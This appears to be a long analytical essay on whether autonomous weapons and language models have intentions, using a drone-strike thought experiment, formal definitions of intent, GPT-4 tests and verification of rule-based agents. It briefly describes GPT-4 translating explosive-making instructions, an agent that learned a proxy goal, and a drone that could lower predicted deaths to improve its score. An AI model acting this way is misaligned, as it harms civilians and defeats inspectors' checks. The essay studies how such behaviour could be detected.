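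Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew did affect their judgements, accounting for roughly 19% of the variation in wrongness and 22% in blame, once the other factors were set aside. When the story said that the robot knew, participants agreed that it did, but they were less ready to say that it *wanted* to pollute the groundwater. Knowledge raised the ratings of wanting, but the averages stayed below the midpoint for all three kinds of agent. In the terms of the depot case, most participants seem to have regarded the harm as foreseen but not intended.

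Participants' agreement that the robot "knew" is weak evidence that they meant it literally, because the story had just told them so. Stuart and Kneer therefore offered other wordings, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants were unwilling to switch to the metaphorical wording, which suggests that they meant what they said. It does not suggest that they were right, because nobody in the study examined a robot. The same people would presumably have attributed knowledge to a robot whose program contained only a table of fertilisers if the story had said that it knew.

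Judgements also shift with factors unrelated to what is inside the machine. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, though the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew, and not significant when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants were wary of excusing the responsible humans. In one earlier study they review, people judged a missile strike equally wrong whether a human, an autonomous drone or a separate AI system made the decision. In another, about 60% of participants said a robot they were shown had no mind.

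In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) repeat a warning from philosophers and computer scientists that psychological language about machines can lead to "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance". For example, a commander who sees a drone behave considerately in training may conclude that it cares about civilians, even though nothing in its software supports that conclusion.

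### Language models

A language model, a program trained on text to continue it, is harder to judge than a robot in a story because it can talk fluently about its own aims. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), advise treating such talk as the lines of a character that the model is playing. If the character says it wants to protect children, it doesn't follow that the model wants anything. They add that role play can still do harm once a model can act in the world. A weapon that fires because it is playing a ruthless commander still kills people, even if it has no intention to kill.

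In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They compare research on the models' internal workings with several philosophical theories of representation, and conclude that the models contain states that represent the world. Desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. The authors find some evidence of these in simple strategic games but call it inconclusive. So a model might well represent a family in a house without having any stable intention toward them.

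In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers proposes terms that leave open whether a system has real beliefs or desires. A system has a "quasi-belief" or "quasi-desire" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief or desire. Engineers do something similar when they speak of functional intentions, although they usually look inside the program as well.

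### "It has no intentions, so it never intends harm"

If the sceptics are right that no machine has intentions, then no machine intends harm to non-combatants. But this gives no assurance of safety. Any statement about every member of an empty class is true, so if a machine has no intentions, it is true both that all its intentions are harmless and that all of them are murderous. Both statements are true of a landmine, which can still kill a child who steps on it.

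Fisher and Dennis also promise in their slides that the machine will *try* to be safe, but a machine that cannot intend harm cannot intend to protect anybody either. Nor can it meet Walzer's demand that soldiers try to spare civilians at some risk to themselves. Skerker and colleagues concede a similar point about reasons, though it does not help their own side. They accept that if these weapons cannot act for the right reasons, they cannot act for the wrong ones either.

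*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses that concession to argue for the weapons. It argues that because real soldiers are likely, but not certain, to act for the right reasons, it is morally preferable to send machines that cannot act for the wrong ones. The argument has some merit, since a soldier who hates the people in the village may look for excuses to shoot them, and a machine without hatred lacks that motive. But the drone in variant A could still fire on the house if it had a goal, predicted that the deaths would serve the goal, and had nothing in its software to rule the plan out.

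The sceptic's argument that machines cannot intend harm because they have no intentions is reassuring only because it uses "intention" in two senses. In the demanding sense, which involves consciousness or original meaning, perhaps no machine has intentions. In the functional sense, some machines do, and in an armed drone this functional state steers the missile. Someone who wants to keep the word for conscious beings can call the drone's state by another name. They would still need to show that the drone never enters that state towards non-combatants, and the sceptic's argument gives no reason to believe this.

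Calling the attack in variant A a malfunction leaves open whether the machine had an intention. The Blog of the APA maintains that these machines cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes". But every component in variant A, from the camera to the fuse, may work as designed. To explain what went wrong, the designers would have to say that the software should not have treated the family's death as a way to obtain a surrender, which describes a functional intention.

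In a note to their 2015 paper, Purves and his co-authors accept that their objection applies to an "autonomous" landmine, which would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary one. Yet they also think that an autonomous mine able to tell civilians from soldiers would be an improvement in that respect. Because an ordinary mine doesn't choose whom to kill, it avoids their objection but also cannot spare civilians.

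### Rules for a machine that has no duties

A machine might have functional intentions and still have no moral duties. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, hold that present autonomous systems are not responsible for what they do and cannot respond to duties. A machine "ought" to do things in the thin sense that a toaster ought to toast bread. They observe that, in this sense, an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised person properly instructs it to, even if the target is an innocent civilian.

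The philosopher Linda Eggert asks which principles about harming apply to a drone like this. The usual ones pair rights with duties, so the family's right not to be killed corresponds to everyone else's duty not to kill them. If the drone has no duties, it is hard to say how its attack violates their right. Eggert thinks that classing their deaths as bad luck, like deaths from lightning, gives too little weight to their rights. Nor does she think it is enough to program the drone to behave *as if* it had duties, since it would have no understanding of being bound by them. That is a fair complaint about the drone as a moral agent, but the family would still be much better off with a drone that behaved this way.

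Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017) that moral constraints, such as the ban on killing one person to save several, do not apply to what robots do. Robots should therefore act as consequentialists would and bring about the best results, even if consequentialism is false as a theory of how people should act. On this view, the drone in variant A would break no constraint by firing on the house if the surrender saved more lives than the missile took. So the premise that was supposed to make the promise trivially true also removes the usual objection to the attack that the promise was supposed to rule out. However, Talbot and his co-authors also think it is sometimes wrong for people to build robots that act in this way.

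Francis and Karhu argue that people may sometimes build a machine to do what a human may not do in the same situation, because programming a machine gives it a disposition, which can have effects before the machine ever acts. They imagine police robots that answer any hostage-taking with lethal force, killing hostages and kidnappers alike. If everyone knows about the robots, there may never be another kidnapping, so it may be permissible to program them this way, although a human operator should not give that order in an actual siege. An army might similarly argue that a drone known to strike munitions depots regardless of who lives next door will discourage enemies from storing munitions beside houses. That argument depends on the deterrent working, and if it fails, the strike can kill the family next door.

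Francis and Karhu's other argument concerns what programmers do not know. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will develop into one of three forms, each fatal to two of them and harmless to the third. A drug would save those two but kill the third. Most people would think it wrong to give the drug once it is clear whom it would kill. Before that is known, programming a medical robot to give it cuts each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so each has reason to agree. This reasoning does not easily apply to variant A, in which a drone kills to force surrenders. Families who live near depots would bear the risk, while much of the benefit would go to the soldiers on both sides, so they have no comparable reason to agree.

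The rarity of a harmful situation does not excuse the makers of a large fleet of machines. According to Francis and Karhu, Talbot and his co-authors suggest that a constraint against harm may weaken faster than the expected benefits as the harm becomes less likely, so a programmer might ignore the constraint for a situation that has only a 0.01% chance of arising. Francis and Karhu doubt the premise and point out that it would help only someone programming a single machine. If a company sells 100,000 driverless cars, each with that 0.01% chance, the probability that the situation never arises is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%. Likewise, an army that installs the same software in a large fleet and sends it on many missions cannot treat variant A as too unlikely to plan for.

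## Definitions of intention that can be tested in software

An inspector checking a drone for functional intentions needs a definition precise enough to apply to a particular program. Several researchers have written such definitions, and none requires settling whether machines have minds. Under these definitions, an intention is whatever meets a set of conditions that someone can check against a program's model of the world, its goals or its behaviour.

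Hal Ashton, a computer scientist at University College London, takes his conditions from criminal law. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), he assumes that intent doesn't need a human brain. He points out that companies can commit crimes that require intent, though he grants that a sceptic could attribute that intent to the people inside the company. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to get at food, which also looks intentional. Like Fisher and Dennis, he thinks intent may be easier to identify in machines, because an expert can look inside them.

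### Intent as criminal lawyers define it

On Ashton's definition, an agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. The agent also directly intends any necessary steps towards the result. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. In variant A of the depot case, the drone kills the family to make the garrison surrender. The deaths are a necessary step towards the surrender, so the drone directly intends them.

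Ashton's definition seems too broad in allowing an aim to be implicit. An agent implicitly aims at a result if it had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. He defends this as a fair description of what courts do when they cannot read a defendant's mind. But holding fire is always less likely to kill the family than striking, so under this definition the drone in variant B, which bombs the depot knowing that the house will collapse, also directly intends the deaths. His next category would then be almost empty, and an inspector who wants to distinguish it from direct intention has to look for explicit aims and necessary steps.

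The next category is *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent foresees as virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows the explosion will kill them. In English law this can be enough for murder. Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the agent is almost certain that it will follow either from the action or from the plan's success. The second condition covers unreliable weapons. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live, but they are sure to die if the plan succeeds. For the same reason, the drone in variant B obliquely intends the deaths even if its missile is unreliable.

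An agent has *ulterior* intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend a result, and is already committed to acting that way should the situation arise. This matters for the word "never" because a drone with fixed software is committed from the day the army deploys it. If its software would lead it to kill a family whenever a garrison could be frightened into surrender, it has ulterior intent even in its hangar, and may keep it for years without meeting such a garrison. Ashton notes with some unease that punishing a machine for this would resemble punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed. But it helps inspectors, who can look for the intent before anybody dies.

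Ashton sets ten requirements for the machine and twelve for the definition. The machine must be able, among other things, to choose between actions, predict their results with its own causal model, make plans, and prefer some states of the world to others, none of which a landmine can do. Under the definition, intention must depend on what the agent believes when it acts, whether or not it succeeds, and the agent must act, so that daydreams don't count as intentions. By that standard, variant C, the case of mistaken identity, remains an accident.

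A definition of intention that requires planning may be too strict. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without planning. It starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A program that has learned to prefer an action because it tends to produce a rewarded result arguably fits this account, though the paper concedes that calling this a belief may be a stretch.

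### The test of the guaranteed outcome

Ashton's definitions are deliberately informal. "Aims at" still has to be defined in terms a computer can calculate, and the best-known attempts use causal models. A causal model describes a situation with variables and equations that specify how some variables determine others. In a model of a runaway trolley, for instance, one variable is 1 if a bystander pulls a lever and 0 if he does not. Two equations specify that five people on the main track die if this variable is 0 and that a man on the side track dies if it is 1.

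The equations allow *interventions*. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller sets one variable by hand, ignores the equation that normally determines it, and solves the remaining equations. The modeller can then coherently suppose that the family dies even though the drone never fires.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), add to the model a set of probabilities for whatever the agent is unsure of and a utility function, which scores each way things could turn out. They assume that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected score. They propose that an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop watering them if they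 were certain to grow regardless.

The published definition is a little more careful. An agent intends to affect an outcome by an action if the outcome belongs to some set of outcomes, *O*, such that

score(action) ≤ score(best alternative, with everything in *O* fixed as the action would have left it),

and no smaller set than *O* has this property. The second condition stops irrelevant outcomes from slipping in alongside the ones that matter.

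Suppose the drone's software scores the military gain at 100, the cost of the munition at 10 and the family's deaths at 30. (The last figure describes the program and doesn't estimate what the family is worth.) In variant A, the strike kills the family, and their deaths cause the surrender. In variant B, the strike destroys the depot and, separately, kills the family. In both variants, the only alternative is to hold fire.

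| | Strike | Hold fire | Hold fire, deaths guaranteed | Hold fire, military gain guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 | 0 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 |
| Variant B | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 | 0 | −30 | 100 |

In variant B, if the deaths are guaranteed, holding fire is worth −30 and striking is worth 60, so the drone still strikes to destroy the depot. If the depot's destruction is guaranteed instead, holding fire is worth 100 and the drone no longer has a reason to strike, so the depot's destruction is what it intends. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also remove the reason to strike, since holding fire would be worth 70. But the definition counts only the smallest set of outcomes that does this, and the depot's destruction is enough by itself, so the deaths are not counted as intended.

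In variant A, the guaranteed deaths cause the surrender. Holding fire is then worth 70 and saves a munition, so the drone no longer has a reason to shoot. The deaths pass the test on their own, so the drone intends to affect whether the family dies. It also intends the surrender, by the same reasoning.

Someone can intend to affect an outcome without intending the way it turns out. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended value be one the agent thinks possible, and that it score at least as well as any other value the agent thinks possible. If the drone in variant A knows that its missile may miss, it has to compare the family's death with their survival. Their death leads to a surrender and their survival does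 not, so death scores higher and is what the drone intends.

This arithmetic follows the traditional distinction between intended and foreseen harm, so it also clears people whom the law would convict. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applied the test to the bomber who wants the insurance money. The payout scores 100, the deaths score some negative number *k*, and the alternative, going shopping, scores 1. Planting the bomb is worth 100 + *k*. Going shopping with the deaths guaranteed is worth 1 + *k*, which is less for any *k*, so by this test the bomber does not intend the deaths. Ashton therefore adds a separate test for oblique intent, which depends only on whether the probability of the side effect, given the action or given its success, exceeds some threshold. This second test needs no utility function and would catch variant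 B. But someone has to choose the threshold, and if it were 0.95, a drone that estimated a 90% chance of the house collapsing would pass.

### Which outcomes, in which circumstances

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott and colleagues show a fault in that further step with an imagined video app. Its software scores a point whenever the user watches, so it shows him addictive clips. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the software but one it cannot influence. The software should count as intending him to "watch" when its clips keep him watching, and not when he is asleep, but the 2018 definition gives the opposite result because it looks only at the best possible outcome.

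Their revised definition ties intention to particular circumstances. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in given circumstances if guaranteeing that outcome there, perhaps together with others, would make some alternative at least as good as what the agent chose, and if no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do. They prove that an agent which meets this definition must also, according to its own model of the world, be an actual cause of the outcome. If the drone in variant A believes that in some circumstances a stray shell will flatten the house whatever the drone does, it does not intentionally cause the deaths in those circumstances. In the simple depot case, which involves no chance, the results are the same as before.

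They also offer a version for systems whose beliefs and scores nobody can read. The inspector changes the world so that the outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent acts differently. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which borrows the definition, describes it as "behavioral rather than mentalistic". In the depot example, engineers could simulate a case in which the family will die whatever the drone does. A drone following the plan in variant A would hold fire and wait for the surrender, while one following variant B would still bomb the depot.

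Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test gives the same results as the original definition under two conditions. The agent must respond to every such change in the way that best serves its goals, and it must leave its alternative only for a strictly higher score. Without those conditions, the test is very easy to pass. For example, a thermostat that stops heating a room that is warm anyway would count as having intended the warmth.

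### Results on trained systems

CoinRun is a video game in which a character crosses a level from left to right, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and another on levels where it could be anywhere. Both appeared to seek the coin in their training levels. When the coin was placed directly in front of each agent, guaranteeing that it would get the coin, the first still went on to the end of the level, while the second stopped heading there. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent had intended to get the coin, because guaranteeing the coin did not change the first agent's behaviour. They admit that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is infeasible in practice.

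They then tried GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended to get him medical help. In another trial, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting, so it had not intended "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first worked towards "monkey" and then moved on, as one would expect of an agent that intends a means to its goal.

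The last trial went less well. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this means the model had translated the text *in order to* teach him to make explosives. Ward and his co-authors suggest two other readings. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the sentence led it to favour being harmless over being helpful. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, which is always a risk when a test works by telling a model things.

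These are demonstrations on single conversations, so they don't show how often the test is right. The test also needs a rule for what counts as a change in a language model's behaviour, since the model may word the same answer differently each time. Ward and his co-authors count only changes of meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) develops a more systematic way to do this. Its method first works out how the meaning of an action, at a chosen level of abstraction, would have differed in another situation, and then turns that meaning into specific words.

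### Measuring without a utility function

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), avoid scores altogether. They start from an event that has already happened, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and model the situation with all its possible moves and their probabilities. A program then calculates the highest and lowest probability of a collision that any reasonable way of driving could have produced. The gap between them is the car's "scope of agency". If it is small, the car could hardly have affected what happened, and nothing follows about its intentions. If it is large, the next step is to see where in the gap the car's actual driving lies:

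intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose the best possible driving would have led to a collision 10% of the time, the worst 90%, and the car's own driving 82%. The car's driving raised the probability of a collision by 0.72 above the minimum, out of a possible 0.80. The quotient is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9, so the car drove almost as if it were trying to hit someone. When the result is unclear, the method generates similar scenarios, such as ones with a slower car or a pedestrian who was visible earlier, and averages over them. In the paper's case study, the method separated "intentional" collisions from "accidental" ones.

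In the original scene, a high quotient would not distinguish variant A of the depot drone from variant B, because bombing the depot and bombing the house both come close to maximising the family's chance of dying. The extra scenarios could separate them. If the family moved to a farmhouse up the road, the drone in variant A would follow and its quotient would stay high, while the quotient in variant B would fall. This is one of several definitions. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and reports that researchers have not agreed on one.

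The more recent *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes that evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and average the scores. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this method. The average might help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a drone, but it measures how far the drone pursues goals in an organised way, not what those goals are, so a drone that went to great lengths to protect non-combatants could score as high as one that hunted them.

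### Whose beliefs, and whose values?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test requires a known utility function and an agent that always maximises it, which Ashton calls a strong assumption. An engineer can check the sums for a drone whose code lists utilities of 100, 10 and 30, but most trained systems contain no such list.

One shortcut is to infer a system's values from the objective its designers trained it to maximise. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal, treats an AI system's objective function as evidence of its purpose, much as courts treat a company's policies as evidence of what the company intended. This may be a reasonable way to judge the designers, but it can be badly wrong about the machine. The first CoinRun agent, for example, was trained to collect the coin but learned to run to the right.

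Another approach is to infer beliefs and values from behaviour. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that takes the first half of a simulated agent's path and estimates what the agent believes and wants. The researchers then altered the estimated beliefs or desires and tested whether the model could predict which goal the agent would now pursue. The right goal was among the model's top five predictions 33–47% of the time and was its first prediction 6–22% of the time. This is well above chance but far too unreliable for an inspector who has to say what a drone would do if the family were certain to die. Language models may be even harder to interpret. An observer can assume that an animal is driven to feed, flee, fight and mate, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers still dispute what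 drives a language model has, if any.

Even correct beliefs and values may not determine what a system will do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, over 3,194 moves in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its choices, then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move according to those beliefs and values. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves even after reasoning, with four directions to choose from. Still,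 a definition of intention that assumes a perfect maximiser may not fit an agent like this.

False beliefs also create a loophole, since what an agent intends depends on its own model of the world. Ashton worries that a learning system could come to hold a particular model because it serves the system's objectives. A drone that loses points for every death it *predicts* can raise its score by predicting fewer deaths than it will cause.

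### Other descriptions and other alternatives

The result for variant A depends on the modeller's choice to make the surrender follow directly from the deaths. Suppose instead that the garrison surrenders when it sees the house in ruins, and that the collapse separately kills the family. Guaranteeing the deaths while the house stands now achieves nothing and scores −30, so the drone does not intend them. Guaranteeing the collapse scores 70, so the drone intends to bring the house down on the family but not to kill them, which is the closeness problem again.

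Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of variables. In their example, a trolley will stop only if it hits a man on the track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the agent does not intend his death, but if a single variable covers both, it does. They think a single variable is right for an agent who cannot even imagine one without the other. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper in logic, instead argues that an agent who intends one thing need not intend another, even if it believes that the two always occur together, because otherwise foreseen side effects would count as intended. This rule is sensible for a theory of intention, but it allows a machine to intend to bring down a house without intending to harm the family it believes is inside. An inspector can address this case by also testing whether the machine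 intends to bring down a house with people inside.

Both definitions compare an action with a "reference set" of other things the agent could have done. Somebody has to choose that set, and the choice affects which results count as intended. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay, because he would get the money either way.

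The same thing can happen in variant A with worse consequences. Suppose the drone could have killed the family with a different missile that costs 15 instead of 10. That plan scores 100 − 15 − 30 = 55. If it is the only alternative in the set, guaranteeing the deaths leaves its score at 55, still below 60, because the family dies under both plans. By this definition, the drone then intended only to save on missiles. Adding "hold fire" to the set restores the right answer. An inspector should therefore insist that it is always included, but for a machine with thousands of options, the missing option will not always be so obvious.

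### A drone that does not care

In variant B, the deaths do not affect the drone's score. The strike scores 90, and holding fire scores 0 even with the deaths guaranteed. The drone still does not intend the deaths. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that has no effect, direct or indirect, on its score. A machine can therefore pass the test in variant B precisely because it gives no weight to human life.

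Making the drone indifferent to deaths greatly increases how many people die. The original drone strikes only when the military gain is worth more than 40, the combined penalty for the munition and the deaths. The indifferent drone strikes whenever the gain is worth more than 10, the penalty for the munition alone, yet it would pass a check for intended harm. Variant A would fail that check even if it were indifferent, because the deaths still affect its score through the surrender.

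A drone can gain slightly from the deaths and still pass the test. If it receives a bonus of 5 for killing the family in variant B, the strike is worth 95, while holding fire with the depot already destroyed is worth 100. The depot alone therefore explains the strike, and the deaths again count as a side effect. The deaths become part of what the drone intends only when the bonus exceeds the 10 deducted for using the munition. This is somewhat reasonable, because a drone with the smaller bonus would not use a missile on the family alone, but few people would want such a drone near their home.

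An inspector can use the same definitions to test whether a drone intends to spare the family. Suppose that the drone in variant B can also wait until the family has gone out, with a penalty of 20 for the delay. Waiting scores 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. The original drone waits, because striking at once would score only 60. If the family were certain to survive either way, striking at once would score 90 and the drone would not wait, so it waits with the intention of keeping them alive. The indifferent drone scores 90 for striking at once, so it does not wait. Neither drone intends to kill the family, but only the original drone intends to spare them, which is much closer to what Walzer asks of soldiers. Both tests take little effort to run, and the second is more informative for anyone living beside a depot.

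## Proving that a rule-based agent never chooses harm it foresees

Inspectors who cannot read a machine's beliefs and goals have to infer them from its behaviour, often with poor results. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, inspectors can read them directly, because programmers write the agent's beliefs, goals and plans as explicit data. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) shows how to use this data to prove that an agent never knowingly chooses a bad outcome.

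### A small program that makes the decisions

The method depends on how engineers divide up the robot's software. Control systems keep an aircraft level or a satellite on course, using continuous quantities such as speed and fuel pressure. A small agent above them makes the choices a pilot would otherwise make, such as where to fly and what to do about a fault. The agent rarely receives exact sensor values. A control system might register a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent receives only a fact such as "a thruster is broken". Because each of these facts is either true or false, the agent can be in only a limited number of situations, and a computer can examine them all.

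The researchers write these agents in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs and goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a guard (what the agent must believe before it may use the plan) and a list of steps. The agent then repeats a cycle, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. It takes in new facts from sensors and messages and updates its beliefs.
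2. It picks one of its intentions. In Gwendolen, an intention is a stack of steps still to be done, along with the event that prompted them.
3. If the next step needs a plan, it finds the plans whose triggers match and whose guards are true, chooses one, and adds its steps to the stack.
4. It carries out the next step, which may change a belief, set a goal or send a command to the control systems.

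In plain pseudocode, part of an agent for the depot drone might look like this:

```
BELIEF RULE
  "strike harms non-combatant" is true if
      the agent believes a person is in the blast area, and
      believes that this person is a non-combatant

PLAN 1
  trigger:  the goal "depot destroyed"
  guard:    the agent does not believe "strike harms non-combatant"
  steps:    aim at the depot
            fire

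PLAN 2
  trigger:  the goal "depot destroyed"
  guard:    the agent believes "strike harms non-combatant"
  steps:    wait one minute
            look at the house again
            return to the goal "depot destroyed"
```

Suppose the camera picks out a woman in the house and the recognition software labels her a non-combatant. If the programmers drew the blast area to include the house, the belief rule applies, so the guard on Plan 1 fails and the drone waits.

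### Searching every run

To check such a program, the researchers use a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder, an extension of a tool that NASA developed for Java programs. It runs the agent's actual code, and whenever the agent reads its sensors, the checker tries each possible reading in turn and continues the run from there. The depot drone checks whether someone is in the blast area and whether that person is a non-combatant, which gives four combinations each time it looks and 64 sequences after three looks. Many of these sequences return the agent to a state the checker has already examined, so the search can finish even though the drone could go on looking forever. If any run breaks the required property, the checker prints that run as a counterexample.

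The engineers only have to list the facts that could reach the agent, without modelling the house, the weather or the explosion.

The pseudocode above contains a mistake that this kind of search would find. The agent checks a plan's guard only when it chooses the plan, but it takes in new facts between steps. In one run, nobody is nearby when the drone chooses Plan 1. While it aims, a child runs into the yard and the camera detects her. The agent now believes that the strike will harm a non-combatant, but the next step on its stack is "fire", so it fires. Ordinary trials could easily miss this, because the child has to appear in the short gap between two steps.

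An engineer could fix the mistake by making the agent check again just before firing. But programmers can also make a Gwendolen agent carry out several steps as one. Combining "aim" and "fire" this way would also remove the counterexample, because the agent would not learn about the child until it had fired. Both versions would pass verification, but the one with the combined step would still kill the child.

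### The central property

*Verifying autonomous systems* gives the property in one line:

B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here B means "the agent believes", ◊ means "at some future moment", ¬ means "not" and I means "the agent intends". The formula means that if the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. In the depot case, φ could be "the depot is destroyed" and *bad* could be "a non-combatant is dead".

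An ordinary safety proof would establish □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments", so that nothing bad ever happens in the world. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) replaces this with □B¬bad, which concerns only the beliefs stored in the agent's memory.

"Intends" also has a narrow technical meaning. Dennis and colleagues count an agent as intending something if it is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it. This is a functional intention in about the simplest form possible. The checker's language is limited as well, since B can apply only to a single basic fact and not to a compound statement like "φ eventually leads to something bad". The central property therefore seems to be a template from which engineers write narrower ones. For the depot drone, they might write:

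□(A fire ⇒ ¬B strike_harms_noncombatant)

A stands for "the agent carries out the action", so this means that the drone never fires while believing that the strike will harm a non-combatant. It is better to check the firing than the intention here, because by the technical definition, a drone that is following Plan 2 and waiting for the family to leave still intends to destroy the depot.

### What the checks found

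In the simplest example, a robot searches a grid of squares for an earthquake survivor. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that it will actually find the survivor, they also had to assume that the sensors are right, the motors work, and the survivor stays put. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the survivor could keep missing each other. That assumption would also be false for a family living beside a depot, because they move around.

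The satellite example is a harder test because its programmers had not written the agent with verification in mind. They had already tried it in simulation and on physical hardware, but the model checker still found gaps where information changed quickly, such as when a thruster broke after the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre. The researchers added plans to cover these gaps. *Verifying autonomous systems* describes another bug, in which a satellite recovering from a burst fuel line received an order to go elsewhere and tried to move to two places at once.

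In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote an agent with 44 plans and checked it against three of Britain's Rules of the Air. Two of the rules can conflict, because an aircraft must turn right to avoid another approaching head-on, but near an aerodrome it must normally make all its turns to the left. The researchers planted an error that made the aircraft start turning right and then turn left, and the checker found it. The demonstration is useful, but it gives little indication of how many unplanned errors the method catches.

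The researchers then changed the agent so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft seemed about to turn left. The agent no longer satisfied the original property, so they rewrote the property. This was reasonable, because a sensible human pilot would also turn left. But a similar change to an armed drone would need close scrutiny, because a programmer who can rewrite the property whenever the machine violates it can make almost any behavior pass the proof.

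The most convincing bug appears in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a larger aircraft study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues that formulated 23 properties. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route without having enough fuel to fly it. Simulated flights had not revealed the bug, because the simulated aircraft always had plenty of fuel. The checker found it in less than six minutes and took almost two hours to confirm that the repaired program no longer had it. So the method can catch some false beliefs, those that the agent's own code produces.

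The same study shows that some of these proofs cover little of what happens in a flight. The researchers expressed three rules about avoiding collisions as one formula: if the agent believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. The route planner and flight controls were responsible for actually turning the aircraft, and the researchers assumed they would work.

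Checking that the aircraft always stayed 500 feet from an intruder required a model of the flight itself. For the same encounter, the model put the closest approach at 1,129 feet and a detailed flight simulator put it at 820 feet. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced its figure to 929 feet, which was still 109 feet too high. The error did not matter here because all three figures were above the legal minimum of 500 feet. The same error in the predicted reach of a blast could decide whether the depot drone counts the house as inside it.

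### Choosing the least bad option

Sometimes every available option leads to something bad, and an agent that strictly obeyed the central property would be unable to act. To handle such cases, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, give an agent an ethical policy for selecting plans. They prove that it chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs.

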